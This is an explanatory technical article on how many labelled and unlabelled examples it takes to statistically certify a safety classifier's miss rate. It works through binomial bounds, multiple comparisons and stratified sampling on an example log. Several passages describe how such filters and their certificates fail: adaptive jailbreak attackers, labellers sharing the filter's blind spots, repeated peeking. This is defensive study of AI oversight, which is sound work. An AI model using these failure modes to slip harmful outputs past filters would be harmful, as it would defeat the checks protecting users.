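# How many labelled and unlabelled examples it takes to certify a safety classifier

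## What a certificate for a safety classifier states

A safety classifier is a model that reads the outputs of another AI system and marks each one as harmful or harmless. Developers place these classifiers, also called guardrails or filters, between a language model and its users, and use the marks to decide whether each output is shown to the user, sent to a human reviewer or blocked. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two that anyone can download. All safety classifiers make mistakes. Counting the mistakes directly would require people to read every output the system will ever produce, so anyone who wants to certify a classifier has to rely on a sample.

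A certificate is an upper bound on the filter's error that holds with a stated probability. Computing one requires labelled outputs, which a trusted person has read and judged, and labelling each one takes time and money. Unlabelled outputs accumulate in the system's logs at almost no cost. How many of each a certificate requires depends first on which error it bounds.

### Errors when harm is rare

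Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) describe the following set-up in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Prompts come from a probability distribution, and a fixed generator, the deployed language model, answers each one. Each prompt and its response form a pair x, which has a true label y of 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The classifier h predicts y from x alone. The deployment distribution is the joint distribution of pairs and their true labels.

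Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter flags 5,000 outputs, of which 950 are harmful and 4,050 are not. It passes the other 995,000, of which 50 are harmful. The company knows only how many outputs the filter flagged and how many it passed, and must pay for labels to find out which are harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the shares in the log equal the shares in the deployment distribution.

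| Measure | Definition | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all outputs that are harmful | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Risk, or overall error | share of all outputs that the filter marks wrongly | 4,100 / 1,000,000 = 0.41% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful outputs that the filter passes | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Miss frequency | share of all outputs that are harmful and passed | 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.005% |
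| False-alarm rate | share of harmless outputs that the filter flags | 4,050 / 999,000 = about 0.41% |

One equation ties these together:

risk = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

Most of learning theory bounds the risk, which is 0.41% for the working filter. A filter that never flags anything would have a lower risk, 0.1%, even though it would miss all 1,000 harmful outputs. The miss rate has a weight of only one in a thousand in the equation, so false alarms account for nearly all of the working filter's risk. If that filter missed 500 harmful outputs instead of 50, its risk would rise from 0.41% to only 0.455%. Even with a very tight certificate on the risk, the company would therefore not know how many harmful outputs the filter misses.

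Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, take a similar position on filters that screen incoming requests. A missed attack can expose the system behind the filter, while a wrongly blocked request mainly causes inconvenience, yet average error counts both errors equally. They cap the miss rate and, within that cap, let through as much benign traffic as possible. The cap alone is not enough, because a filter that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

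Miss frequency is the natural measure of how much harm reaches users. It is a poor measure of the filter's own quality, because a system that seldom produces harmful outputs has a low miss frequency even with no filter. Here it could never exceed 0.1%. Converting between miss frequency and miss rate requires the prevalence, which the company does not know either. The company wants to certify a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. In the log, that limit is 100 missed outputs, or a miss frequency of 0.01%, and the filter's true figures are half of these limits.

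### Probably approximately correct

The standard form of guarantee goes back to Leslie Valiant, who in 1984 proposed to judge a learning procedure by whether its result is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" stands for a tolerance ε, the largest error that the guarantee allows. "Probably" stands for a failure probability δ, the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the formal version. A procedure turns a sample S of labelled examples into a classifier ĥ, and the guarantee is

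P( er(ĥ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where er(ĥ) is the classifier's error under the data distribution and the probability runs over the random draw of S. The inequality has to hold for every data distribution and for every true labelling that the theory admits. A procedure that works only on convenient data does not qualify.

In a certificate the bound itself comes out of the data. Write R(h) for whichever error measure matters and U(S) for a number that the certifier computes from the sample. Then U(S) is a certificate if

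P( R(h) ≤ U(S) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the company, R is the miss rate and δ is 0.05, and the certification succeeds if U(S) comes out at 0.10 or lower.

The 95% describes the procedure. Over many repetitions with fresh samples, it produces a limit below the true miss rate at most one time in twenty. People often misread the 95% as the probability that this filter's miss rate lies below the limit, but that rate is fixed at 5% in the log, and only the sample varies. A clean sample needs the same caution. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model whose true rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark.

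The same guarantee can also be stated as a hypothesis test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a language model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data let it reject that assumption. δ then limits the probability of certifying an unsafe system, but not the probability of refusing to certify one that is good enough. The company's filter, with a true miss rate of 5%, is good enough to certify, but with too few labels it will usually fail. A failed certification is therefore weak evidence against a filter unless the sample was large enough for a good filter to usually pass.

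### Hypothesis classes and marginals

None of this has yet involved how the filter came about. Once training enters the picture, so do a few terms from learning theory.

A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers the training procedure can choose from. Suppose a filter gives each output a harm score between 0 and 1 and flags every output that scores at or above a threshold. Each possible threshold defines one classifier, and these classifiers form the class.

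The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The threshold class has VC dimension 1 because a threshold can be set to flag or pass any single output, but no threshold can flag the lower-scoring of two outputs while passing the higher-scoring one. Hanneke recalls that PAC learning from a finite number of labels is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of labels needed grows with the VC dimension.

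Modern filters have an enormous VC dimension. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied classifiers built from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with a simplified attention mechanism in which each position draws only on its highest-scoring positions. With W adjustable weights, L layers and inputs of length T, the VC dimension of these classifiers is at most of order LW log(TW), and some transformers come close to this bound. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 has about 8 billion weights and 32 layers. If the formula carries over to it, L times W alone is more than 250 billion, far more than the number of examples anyone could label. A guarantee that has to cover every setting of all the weights is therefore vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

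The marginal is the deployment distribution without its labels, and it is all the company can learn from unlabelled outputs. For example, the company can work out from its log that 2% of responses contain computer code, but it cannot learn how many of these are malicious by collecting more of them without labels.

Theorists also distinguish two settings by whether some classifier in the class is guaranteed to make no errors. In the realizable setting there is such a classifier, for example when a single threshold separates every harmful output from every harmless one. In the agnostic setting there may be no such classifier, for example when a chemistry lesson and a recipe for a poison receive the same score but different labels. For most purposes, safety filters belong in the agnostic setting. Many of the sharpest theorems, including Hanneke's, hold for the realizable setting, so applying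 them to safety filters requires care.

### Three different tasks

The word "certify" covers three tasks, and their label requirements differ by orders of magnitude.

The company has to certify a finished classifier, a filter that will not change, using a held-out sample of labelled outputs that played no part in training or choosing it. The number of labels needed then doesn't depend on the hypothesis class. A filter with 8 billion weights needs no more labels than a list of forbidden words with the same error rates, because the company only has to estimate how often one fixed rule is wrong. This no longer holds if the company uses the sample to choose a filter. If it tries twenty and keeps the best, that filter may have scored highest by luck. Jawad and colleagues have a pool of N candidate system prompts for one filter, and the simpler of their two methods corrects for this by dividing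 the permitted failure probability, δ, by N. With twenty candidates and an overall δ of 5%, each candidate has to pass with a δ of 0.25%.

Learning a classifier with a guarantee is harder, because training and the bound use the same sample. The bound must hold for every classifier that training might have returned, so it depends on the richness of the class, measured by the VC dimension or something finer. Lamb and colleagues use a finer measure. They adapt an existing guardrail model with very few trainable parameters, and the bound's complexity penalty depends only on the length of the compressed description of that adaptation. This lets them train and certify on the same labels.

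The remaining task is to certify a learner's error from unlabelled data, before anyone has labelled it. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) studies this task for distribution-fixed learners, which are designed with full knowledge of the marginal. Its simplest example has n equally likely points, of which all but at most √n carry the same label. With n = 1,000,000, that leaves up to 1,000 exceptions, the same proportions as in the company's log. A learner that obtains one label and gives it to every point has an expected error of order 1/√n, here around one in a thousand. The same learner may do badly on a marginal that puts much more weight on the exceptions, and ruling out such marginals takes on the order of √n unlabelled points, or roughly a thousand. In this theory a certifier must never underestimate the error on average, whatever the marginal, so it can certify the learner's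 low error only once it has about that many points.

The example is elegant theory, but the learner would be useless as a safety filter because it nearly always declares everything harmless. The guarantee concerns the risk, which can be low when harm is rare even if the classifier misses every harmful case.

Confusing these tasks makes developers either too pessimistic or too confident. A developer who mistakes a learning bound for the number of examples needed to check a finished filter will wrongly conclude that certification is hopeless. One who tunes a filter on a sample and then treats that sample as held out will publish a certificate that the sample does not support.

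### Accurate, and known to be accurate

The company's filter has a miss rate of 5% before anyone labels outputs for the certificate. The labels are used only to prove that rate. The distinction matters because, in some problems, proving the rate takes far more examples than training the classifier.

*The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman) defines two label counts for active learning, where the procedure selects which examples to label. The first is the number of labels after which the procedure's classifier has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second, the verifiable count, also requires the procedure to output a valid bound on that error that is no larger than ε. In the paper's example, points are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, and the positive points either fill a single interval or are absent. The positive points can be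 thought of as harmful outputs.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the harmful interval covers a tenth of the line. Finding a point in the interval takes about ten random labels on average. A binary search, which halves the remaining stretch with each label, then finds each end in about ten more, for a total of about thirty. If there is no harmful interval, the procedure's default answer, that everything is harmless, is exactly correct without any labels. But proving it requires labels in a constant fraction of the line's 1,000 stretches of width 0.001, since any of them might contain harm. Safety certification resembles this second case more than the first, because harm is rare and the claim to prove is that very little of it remains.

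An assumption can make a proof appear to need fewer labels than it does. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) describes a list of n items in which all the ones come before all the zeros. Someone who knows the list has this order can find the boundary with log₂ n measurements, but verifying the result without that knowledge takes all n. If the company's log were sorted by harm score and every harmful output ranked above every harmless one, about 20 labels would locate the boundary among 1,000,000 outputs. Verifying that the log is in this order would take labels for all 1,000,000.

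Finding a good classifier can take fewer labels than verifying that it is good, and the gap is widest for procedures that choose which examples to have labelled. Balcan and colleagues note that when the labelled examples are drawn at random, the two counts often agree up to a constant factor. When *Activized Learning* appeared in 2011, every published bound for active learning in the agnostic setting also covered procedures that verify their own results, so it remained open whether skipping verification would reduce the number of labels needed. The answer doesn't affect certification, because even a good filter must be verified to be certified.

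### The assumptions

Every certificate depends on conditions that its own sample cannot fully check.

The labelled outputs must be independent draws from the deployment distribution, or the certifier must know exactly how the sampling departs from that. Outputs in a log may not be independent. If one user sends the same jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) forty times in an afternoon, the log gains forty harmful outputs, but they are hardly forty independent pieces of evidence about the filter. It helps to draw outputs at random from a long log rather than label those from one busy hour.

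The certificate also holds only while the system stays the same. According to Lamb and colleagues, this includes the generator's weights, the decoding procedure that turns its probabilities into text, the system prompt that instructs it, and the distribution of prompts from users. Changing any of these creates a new deployment distribution, to which the old certificate does not apply. A certificate can cover hostile prompts. Egida, one of the benchmarks on which they certify filters, consists of jailbreak attempts, and the guarantee holds there as long as future attempts come from the same distribution. Attackers who study the filter and change their methods violate that condition, so this assumption is probably the most fragile one for a public system.

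Finally, the labels must be right. The theory assumes that each prompt-response pair has a fixed true label, but human labellers disagree and tire, and the labeller is increasingly another language model. Feng and colleagues warn that treating such a model's verdicts as the truth can invalidate the statistical guarantee. They describe a labeller by two rates, the share of bad outputs it marks as bad and the share of good outputs it wrongly marks as bad. When harm is rare, even a low rate of wrong marks can produce more false reports of missed harm than real ones. Among the company's 995,000 unflagged outputs, a labeller that wrongly marks one harmless output in a thousand as bad would add about 995 false reports to at most 50 real misses. That error at least makes the filter look worse than it is. If the labeller instead overlooks the same kinds of harm as the filter, those misses go uncounted,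 and the company certifies a miss rate far below the true one.

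## How many labels a finished classifier needs

To certify a finished filter, the company draws outputs at random, pays people to label them, and counts how often the filter's mark disagrees with the label. If the true error rate is R, each comparison has probability R of showing an error, independently of the others. The number of errors in n labels therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

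### A sample without errors

Suppose the filter makes no errors on n labelled outputs. If its true error rate were ε or higher, the chance of such a clean sample would be at most (1 − ε)^n. To certify an error below ε, the company needs that chance to be no larger than the failure probability δ:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

At 95% confidence, a tolerance of 1% takes 299 clean labels and a tolerance of 0.1% takes 2,995. For small ε the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 3/ε at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at a tolerance of 1% raises the count only from 299 to 459, while a tolerance ten times tighter takes about ten times as many labels.

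A better analysis of the same labels would not reduce the number needed. Suppose that one filter is perfect, another errs on 1% of outputs, and the unlabelled outputs look the same for both. After 298 labels, the flawed filter still has a slightly more than 5% chance of showing no errors. A certifier who accepts that result will pass the flawed filter too often, and one who rejects it will also reject the perfect filter. Certification from random labels alone therefore takes at least on the order of 1/ε labels.

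### A sample with errors

Most filters make some errors, and the certificate then has to exceed the observed error rate R̂ by some margin γ. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives the simplest margin:

P( R ≥ R̂ + γ ) ≤ exp(−2nγ²), so n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence this comes to 14,979 labels, or about 15,000. Halving the margin quadruples the count.

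Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the error rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate near 50%, where chance moves the count most. Safety filters have much lower error rates. The relative-entropy Chernoff bound takes the observed rate into account. It uses a measure of how far apart two rates a and b are,

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

and the chance of observing a rate of r or lower, when the true rate R is higher than r, is at most exp(−n · kl(r‖R)). The certificate is the largest R for which n · kl(R̂‖R) is still no more than ln(1/δ). With no errors, kl(0‖R) equals −ln(1 − R), and the bound gives back the 299 labels exactly.

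The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. After k errors in n labels, with k below n, the bound is the rate U at which the chance of k or fewer errors equals δ:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

If the true error rate were above U, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be less than δ. A spreadsheet can solve the equation for U. Jawad and colleagues prove that this exact bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. The chance of k or fewer errors falls as the true rate rises, and by Hoeffding's inequality it is at most δ when the true rate is R̂ + γ, so U cannot be higher than R̂ + γ.

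The three bounds can differ a good deal at 95% confidence:

| Errors in the sample | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 299 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 11 of 179 | 6.1% | 9.97% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| 61 of 14,979 | 0.41% | 0.50% | 0.55% | 1.41% |

The exact bound is the best choice for a certificate when each prediction is marked right or wrong. The Chernoff bound also covers graded losses, such as a severity score between 0 and 1, to which the binomial distribution doesn't apply. Its formula also appears in bounds for classifiers certified on their own training data. Hoeffding's formula is useful for planning, before anyone has an estimate of the error rate.

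Many evaluations report Wilson intervals, which are usually narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned audit of a commercial API that screens messages for fraud and abuse, uses them because intervals based on the normal approximation understate the uncertainty in a few hundred items. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects them and uses Clopper–Pearson, because Wilson intervals can fall short of their stated confidence for rates near 0 and 1, and the rates of rare errors are near 0. After 299 labelled examples with no errors, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.90%, but a filter with a true error rate just above 0.90% has a 6.8% chance of producing that result. Wilson intervals are fine for describing results, but a certificate with a stated failure probability of 5% needs the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

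A number of labels of order 1/γ² is also necessary. To certify a filter whose true rate lies γ below the permitted rate R, the sample must be large enough to distinguish the two rates. The expected numbers of errors in n labelled examples differ by nγ, while chance moves either count by roughly √(nR(1 − R)). The difference exceeds this variation only when n reaches some multiple of R(1 − R)/γ². By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other use of the right-or-wrong marks separates two given rates better than counting errors and setting a cut-off. When errors are rare and the margin is about as large as R itself, the expression shrinks to roughly 1/R, so the 1/ε count is the case of this rule that needs the fewest labels.

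### The miss rate in the running example

For the company's 10% limit on the miss rate, only the harmful outputs in the sample count towards n. The company needs 29 harmful outputs if the classifier misses none of them, since 0.9^29 is 4.7%, and 46 if it misses one.

Only one output in a thousand is harmful, so finding 29 harmful outputs means labelling about 29,000 randomly chosen outputs on average. To be 95% sure of finding 29, the company should budget for about 38,400 labels. Alternatively, it can keep labelling until it has found 29. The certificate is still valid in that case, because the stopping point depends only on how many harmful outputs it has found, not on whether the filter caught them.

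Certifying the miss frequency instead would hardly be cheaper. A limit of 0.01% of all outputs takes 29,956 random labels without a single miss.

These counts are enough for a filter that never misses. The company's filter misses 5% of harmful outputs, so its chance of catching all 29 is 0.95^29, or 23%. More than three times out of four, the company would pay for 29,000 labels and get no certificate, even though the filter's miss rate is half the allowed maximum. To pass this test four times out of five, a filter would need a true miss rate below about 0.8%.

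A larger sample leaves room for some misses:

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed | Chance that a 5% filter passes | Random labels, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 29,000 |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 46,000 |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 103,000 |
| 167 | 10 | 78% | 167,000 |
| 179 | 11 | 81% | 179,000 |

The smallest sample that gives at least an 80% chance of passing has 179 harmful examples, so the company needs about 180,000 labels. At one minute per label, that is 3,000 hours of reading. The company has to set the sample size and the number of permitted misses before it starts labelling.

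The number of labels needed depends heavily on how far the filter's true miss rate is below the limit. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% has an 88% chance of passing a test that uses 61 harmful examples and allows up to two misses. Improving the filter before certifying it could therefore reduce the number of labels the company needs by two thirds. Relaxing the limit would have a similar effect, though it would also make the certificate less useful.

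Nearly all of these labels go to harmless outputs, which have to be labelled to find the harmful ones. A company that could choose which outputs to label might need far fewer labels, but it would have to correct for how it chose them.

### Comparing filters and looking more than once

The counts so far are for a single filter and a single look at the results. To compare K candidate thresholds or filters, the company divides δ among them, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(K/δ) in the formulas above. The zero-miss count rises from 29 harmful examples to 57 with 20 candidates, and to 94 with 1,000. Because the count grows only logarithmically with K, even a large comparison is practical, provided that the company fixes the list of candidates before it sees the results. The bounds for training data include a similar term. Lamb and colleagues add log₂ K bits, rounded up, to record which of K configurations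 the developer chose.

When harmful examples are scarce, even a modest correction can determine whether any prompt can be certified. On Deepset, a public collection of prompt-injection attacks (inputs that try to override a model's instructions), Jawad and colleagues had 149 malicious examples for certification and allowed a failure probability of 10%. A prompt tested alone could miss up to 9 of them and still have its miss rate certified at or below 10%. With the correction for 20 candidate prompts, it could miss only 5. None of the 20 prompts in their fixed pool could be certified at 10% with either of the two models they used as the filter.

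The company can test several thresholds on a single score without the correction. Raising the threshold flags fewer outputs, so the miss rate can only rise or stay the same. The company lists the thresholds in advance, tests them from lowest to highest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It makes a mistake only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true miss rate is too high, and that single test has at most a 5% chance of error.

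The correction for K candidates no longer holds once test results influence the candidates, as when a developer reads the missed examples, rewrites the filter and tests it again on the same sample. CRISP, the second method of Jawad and colleagues, allows this kind of repeated testing by restricting what the certification set reveals. It first computes a bound for each new prompt on the training data. If that bound is too high, CRISP rejects the prompt without using the certification set. Otherwise, it checks the prompt on the certification data. If they give a tighter bound, it releases only the training bound, which reveals only that the check succeeded. If they don't, it releases a rounded estimate and counts a failure, and the search stops after a fixed number of failures. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings, compared with eight for the fixed pool.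 In 50 repeated splits of one dataset, at each of two limits, every certified prompt also stayed within its limit on separate test data.

Reusing a test set sometimes does little damage. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, present an output filter that scores a response token by token as the language model writes it. They searched for a rule to turn these scores into a decision, and chose one with two cut-offs. The filter's average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful responses caught, was 83.6 on six benchmarks and 83.3 on the halves held out from that search. The small difference suggests that the search did little overfitting, as a rule with only two adjustable numbers can't fit a test set's quirks closely. But the bounds above don't apply directly to an F1 score, because it is not the share of errors in a random sample. A certificate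 would need separate counts of misses and false alarms.

Looking at the results early is another form of reuse. Suppose the company checks after 29 harmful examples, allowing no misses. If the filter fails, the company continues to 46 examples, allowing one miss, and then to 61, allowing two. Each check on its own has just under a 5% chance of passing a filter whose true miss rate is exactly 10%. But the chance that such a filter passes at least one of the first two checks is 7.2%, and for all three it is 9.0%. If the company kept checking this way forever, the filter would be certain to pass eventually. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. If nobody knows how many looks there will be, the shares can shrink so that their total never exceeds 5%, for example with 61% of the 5% for the first look, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

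Certifying each kind of harm separately also raises the count, but may be worth the extra labels. The API that Tuzhykov tested caught 774 of 814 messages written by perpetrators, but only 68 of 107 third-party reports of ongoing harm when run without the settings it offers for such reports. A single miss rate over all harmful messages would largely hide the weaker performance on reports. If the company wanted to certify a miss rate of at most 10% in each of six categories, with 95% confidence in all six together, it would need 46 harmful examples per category with no misses, or 276 in total. Finding them would take about 276,000 random labels if harm were spread evenly over the categories.

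### Labelling mistakes

Even if annotators recognised every harmful output, they would wrongly mark about 180 of the 180,000 random outputs as harmful, at the rate assumed earlier of one harmless output in a thousand. The filter passes nearly all of these, so the company would count them as misses. It would count 360 harmful outputs and 188 misses instead of 180 and 9, and the filter would appear to miss 52% of harmful outputs instead of 5%.

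To keep the apparent miss rate below 6%, the annotators could wrongly mark as harmful no more than about one in 94,000 harmless outputs. No one labels text that accurately on a first reading. The practical solution is to reread every output marked harmful, which adds only 360 readings to the 180,000.

A second reading of those outputs cannot reveal harm that the annotators overlooked. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is 15%, so it misses 27 of the 180 harmful outputs. If the annotators overlook 20 of those 27, perhaps because the harm is in a language they read poorly, they record 160 harmful outputs and 7 misses. The exact bound is then 8.1%, and the company certifies a filter that is well over its limit. More labels from the same annotators would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. The company should therefore also send a random share of the outputs marked harmless to a more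 expert reader.

Disputed labels can outnumber the errors that a test is meant to measure. In Tuzhykov's audit, labels from a language model whose family had generated none of the test cases differed from the final labels on 76 of 2,332 cases, or 3.3%. The API's measured false-alarm rate on English text was 1.3%. Tuzhykov reviewed every dispute and kept the labels, but no second person annotated the cases. The confidence intervals account only for sampling error, and even a few wrong labels among the harmless cases would noticeably change a rate of 1.3%.

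The filter's decisions can also vary between runs. The same API gave differing decisions across three runs on 74 of the 2,332 cases. The binomial argument still holds if the company runs the filter once on each sampled output, as it would in deployment. It fails if someone reruns the filter on the misses and keeps the better answer.

### What published figures support

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper–Pearson intervals to the language model itself. They fix one prompt, sample responses, and bound the probability that the model produces a harmful one. An oracle (a word list, a classifier or a human) decides whether each response is harmful. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, none of their samples contained a harmful response, yet the upper limits at 95% confidence ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. By the zero-error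 formula, those limits correspond to about 95 and 11 responses respectively. A safety certificate needs only the upper limit, but their intervals are two-sided, which raises the number of labels a clean sample needs for a tolerance of 1% from 299 to 368.

They also search for harmful responses directly, by following the branches of possible text that look most dangerous and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. This gives a lower limit on the probability of harm that doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled. For one prompt about explosives, the search proved that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful response with a probability of at least 6 in 10 million, while sampling could only show that the probability was below 4.9%. The search can prove that a model is capable of harm, but certifying that harm is rare still takes a large sample. Their limits also apply only to the generator's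 responses to one prompt, so they don't bound the errors of a filter.

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) relates safety to the amount of labelled data differently. Its framework pairs an AI model with a safety classifier and uses a labelled set, called internal test data, to estimate how far the classifier can be trusted. It then picks the best available action whose estimated chance of being unsafe stays below a limit set by the user. Because the same data also guide the classifier's training, they cannot serve as an ordinary held-out sample. The framework compensates with "conservative testing", which considers all outputs within a certain distance of the classifier's output on each test example and uses the least favourable ones in the estimate.

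Their main theorem says that the expected amount of internal test data needed to keep both kinds of error below α is at most

A · α^(−d),

where A is a constant and d is the dimension of the input. If d is 10, halving the permitted error multiplies this limit by 1,024. For a finished filter with a clean sample, halving the tolerance only doubles the number of labels. The difference arises because Kim and colleagues have to find out which actions are safe across the whole input space. Their guarantee also depends on choosing a large enough distance for the conservative test, and in the language experiment a pretrained model supplied the harm labels. The results there can be no better than that model's judgement.

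Other published figures cannot be used to certify a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand queries. This is a sensible measure of how hard attackers have to work, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because testers adapt their queries to what has already failed, so the queries aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution.

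Jawad and colleagues do report the necessary counts for their output filters. One filter reads a language model's responses and blocks those that reveal its confidential system prompt. The untouched test set contained 52 harmful responses, and the version of the filter tuned with CRISP had a reported miss rate of 0.08, which corresponds to 4 misses. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 4 misses in 52 is 16.7% at 95% confidence. This is well below the 30% limit for which the filter was tuned, but above the company's limit of 10%. If the filter kept missing one harmful response in thirteen, bringing the bound down to 10% would take nearly 500 harmful examples.

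The certificate would also apply only to responses like those in the test set, which combined a public dataset with automatically generated attacks on invented system prompts. The same filter blocked 16 of the 40 harmless test responses, which is a large loss of usability. More than half of the test set was harmful, so 92 labels were enough to find 52 harmful responses. Finding as many by random sampling from the company's log would take about 52,000 labels.

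## Choosing which outputs to label

The filter has already given every output in the log a harm score, so the company can use the scores at no extra cost. If most harmful outputs have high scores, the company will need fewer than 180,000 labels if it labels more of the high-scoring outputs and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

### Stratified sampling

The simplest method divides the log into score bands, or strata, before anyone labels anything, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose stratum j contains a share w_j of all outputs, of which a true share p_j are misses. If a share p̂_j of its n_j labelled outputs are misses, the estimated miss frequency and its variance are

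R̂ = Σ w_j p̂_j and Var(R̂) = Σ w_j² p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j.

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is smallest when n_j is proportional to w_j √(p_j(1 − p_j)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. The company doesn't know p_j and has to guess it from the scores. If it guesses zero for the lowest-scoring stratum, that stratum gets no labels under this rule.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds at any sample size. For a stratified sample, as *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) shows, it involves the shares and sample sizes of the strata:

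P( R ≥ R̂ + γ ) ≤ exp( −2γ² / Σ(w_j²/n_j) ).

This bound is too loose for rare harm. With 51,000 labels in a stratum that makes up 98.5% of the log, the margin is about 5,300 outputs per million, while the company can tolerate only about a hundred misses in total. The company does better to compute an exact Clopper–Pearson limit U_j for each stratum, with failure probabilities δ_j that add up to δ, and certify Σ w_j U_j. A stratum that is completely labelled has no sampling error, so it needs no share of δ.

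### Working through the company's log

The company first labels all 5,000 flagged outputs and finds 950 harmful ones. If the filter missed M others, its miss rate is M/(950 + M), which stays within 10% up to M = 105. The company must therefore rule out 106 or more misses among the 995,000 unflagged outputs. A test that allows up to 10 misses requires labelling about 159,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs, and the filter passes it 82% of the time. The total is about 164,000 labels, hardly fewer than before, because most of the labels still go to searching for misses among the unflagged outputs.

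Now suppose that the 10,000 highest-scored unflagged outputs contain 48 of the 50 misses, and the company labels all of those too. It then knows of 998 harmful outputs, 48 of them missed. With m further misses in the remaining 985,000 outputs, which will be called the tail, the miss rate is (48 + m)/(998 + m). This stays within 10% up to m = 57. A clean random sample of n tail outputs rules out 58 or more if

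(1 − 58/985,000)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 50,875.

Adding the 15,000 outputs already labelled brings the total to about 66,000. The tail actually contains two misses, but the sample includes neither about 90% of the time.

| Labelled in full | Random labels elsewhere | Misses allowed in that sample | Total labels | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180,000 | 11 | 180,000 | 81% |
| Flagged outputs | 159,000 | 10 | 164,000 | 82% |
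| Flagged and top 10,000, which contain 25 misses | 111,000 | 4 | 126,000 | 84% |
| Flagged and top 10,000, which contain 48 misses | 51,000 | 0 | 66,000 | 90% |
| Flagged and top 10,000, which contain all 50 misses | 53,000 | 0 | 68,000 | 100% |

The perfect ranking in the last row needs slightly more labels than a nearly perfect one, because the company finds two more misses at the top and is therefore allowed only 55 in the tail instead of 57. Better scores raise the chance of passing, but beyond a certain point they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

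The company can calculate the size of the tail sample after labelling the top 10,000 outputs, because it labels all of them rather than a random sample. If it also avoids drawing the same tail output twice, about 49,600 labels are enough.

Once the company labels whole strata, it certifies the miss rate only in this log, which is itself a sample of what the system will produce. To cover future outputs from the same distribution, the company could split the 5% equally between the chance involved in drawing the log and the chance involved in sampling from it. The limit on misses in the log then falls from 105 to 84, the tail sample grows to about 98,000, and the total comes to about 113,000. The saving is smaller, but the total is still well below 180,000.

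### Importance sampling

Instead of dividing the log into bands, the company can give each output its own probability q(x) of being the next one drawn, and weight each result by 1/q(x). With N outputs in the log and ℓ(x) equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n draws is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(x_i) / (N q(x_i)).

An output that is twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance is

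Var(R̂) = (1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ ℓ(x)/q(x) − R² ],

where the sum now runs over the whole log. The variance is zero if q is proportional to ℓ, which would require knowing every miss in advance. A score is a substitute for that knowledge.

Suppose the company takes half its draws from the top 10,000 unflagged outputs and half from the tail. The variance falls to about a tenth of that under uniform sampling, and the two tail misses account for four fifths of the remaining variance. With 20,000 draws, each miss found in the top 10,000 counts as one miss in the estimate, and each miss found in the tail counts as 98.5. The sample has a 2% chance of including either of the tail misses, so the estimate is nearly always close to 48 and the results look stable.

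The usual 95% limit, which assumes the estimate follows a bell curve, would be about 59 misses, or a miss rate of 5.9%. But if the tail held 58 misses, enough to put the filter over its maximum allowed miss rate, 20,000 draws would include none of them 55% of the time. The company would then wrongly certify the filter more than half the time, even though the stated failure probability is 5%.

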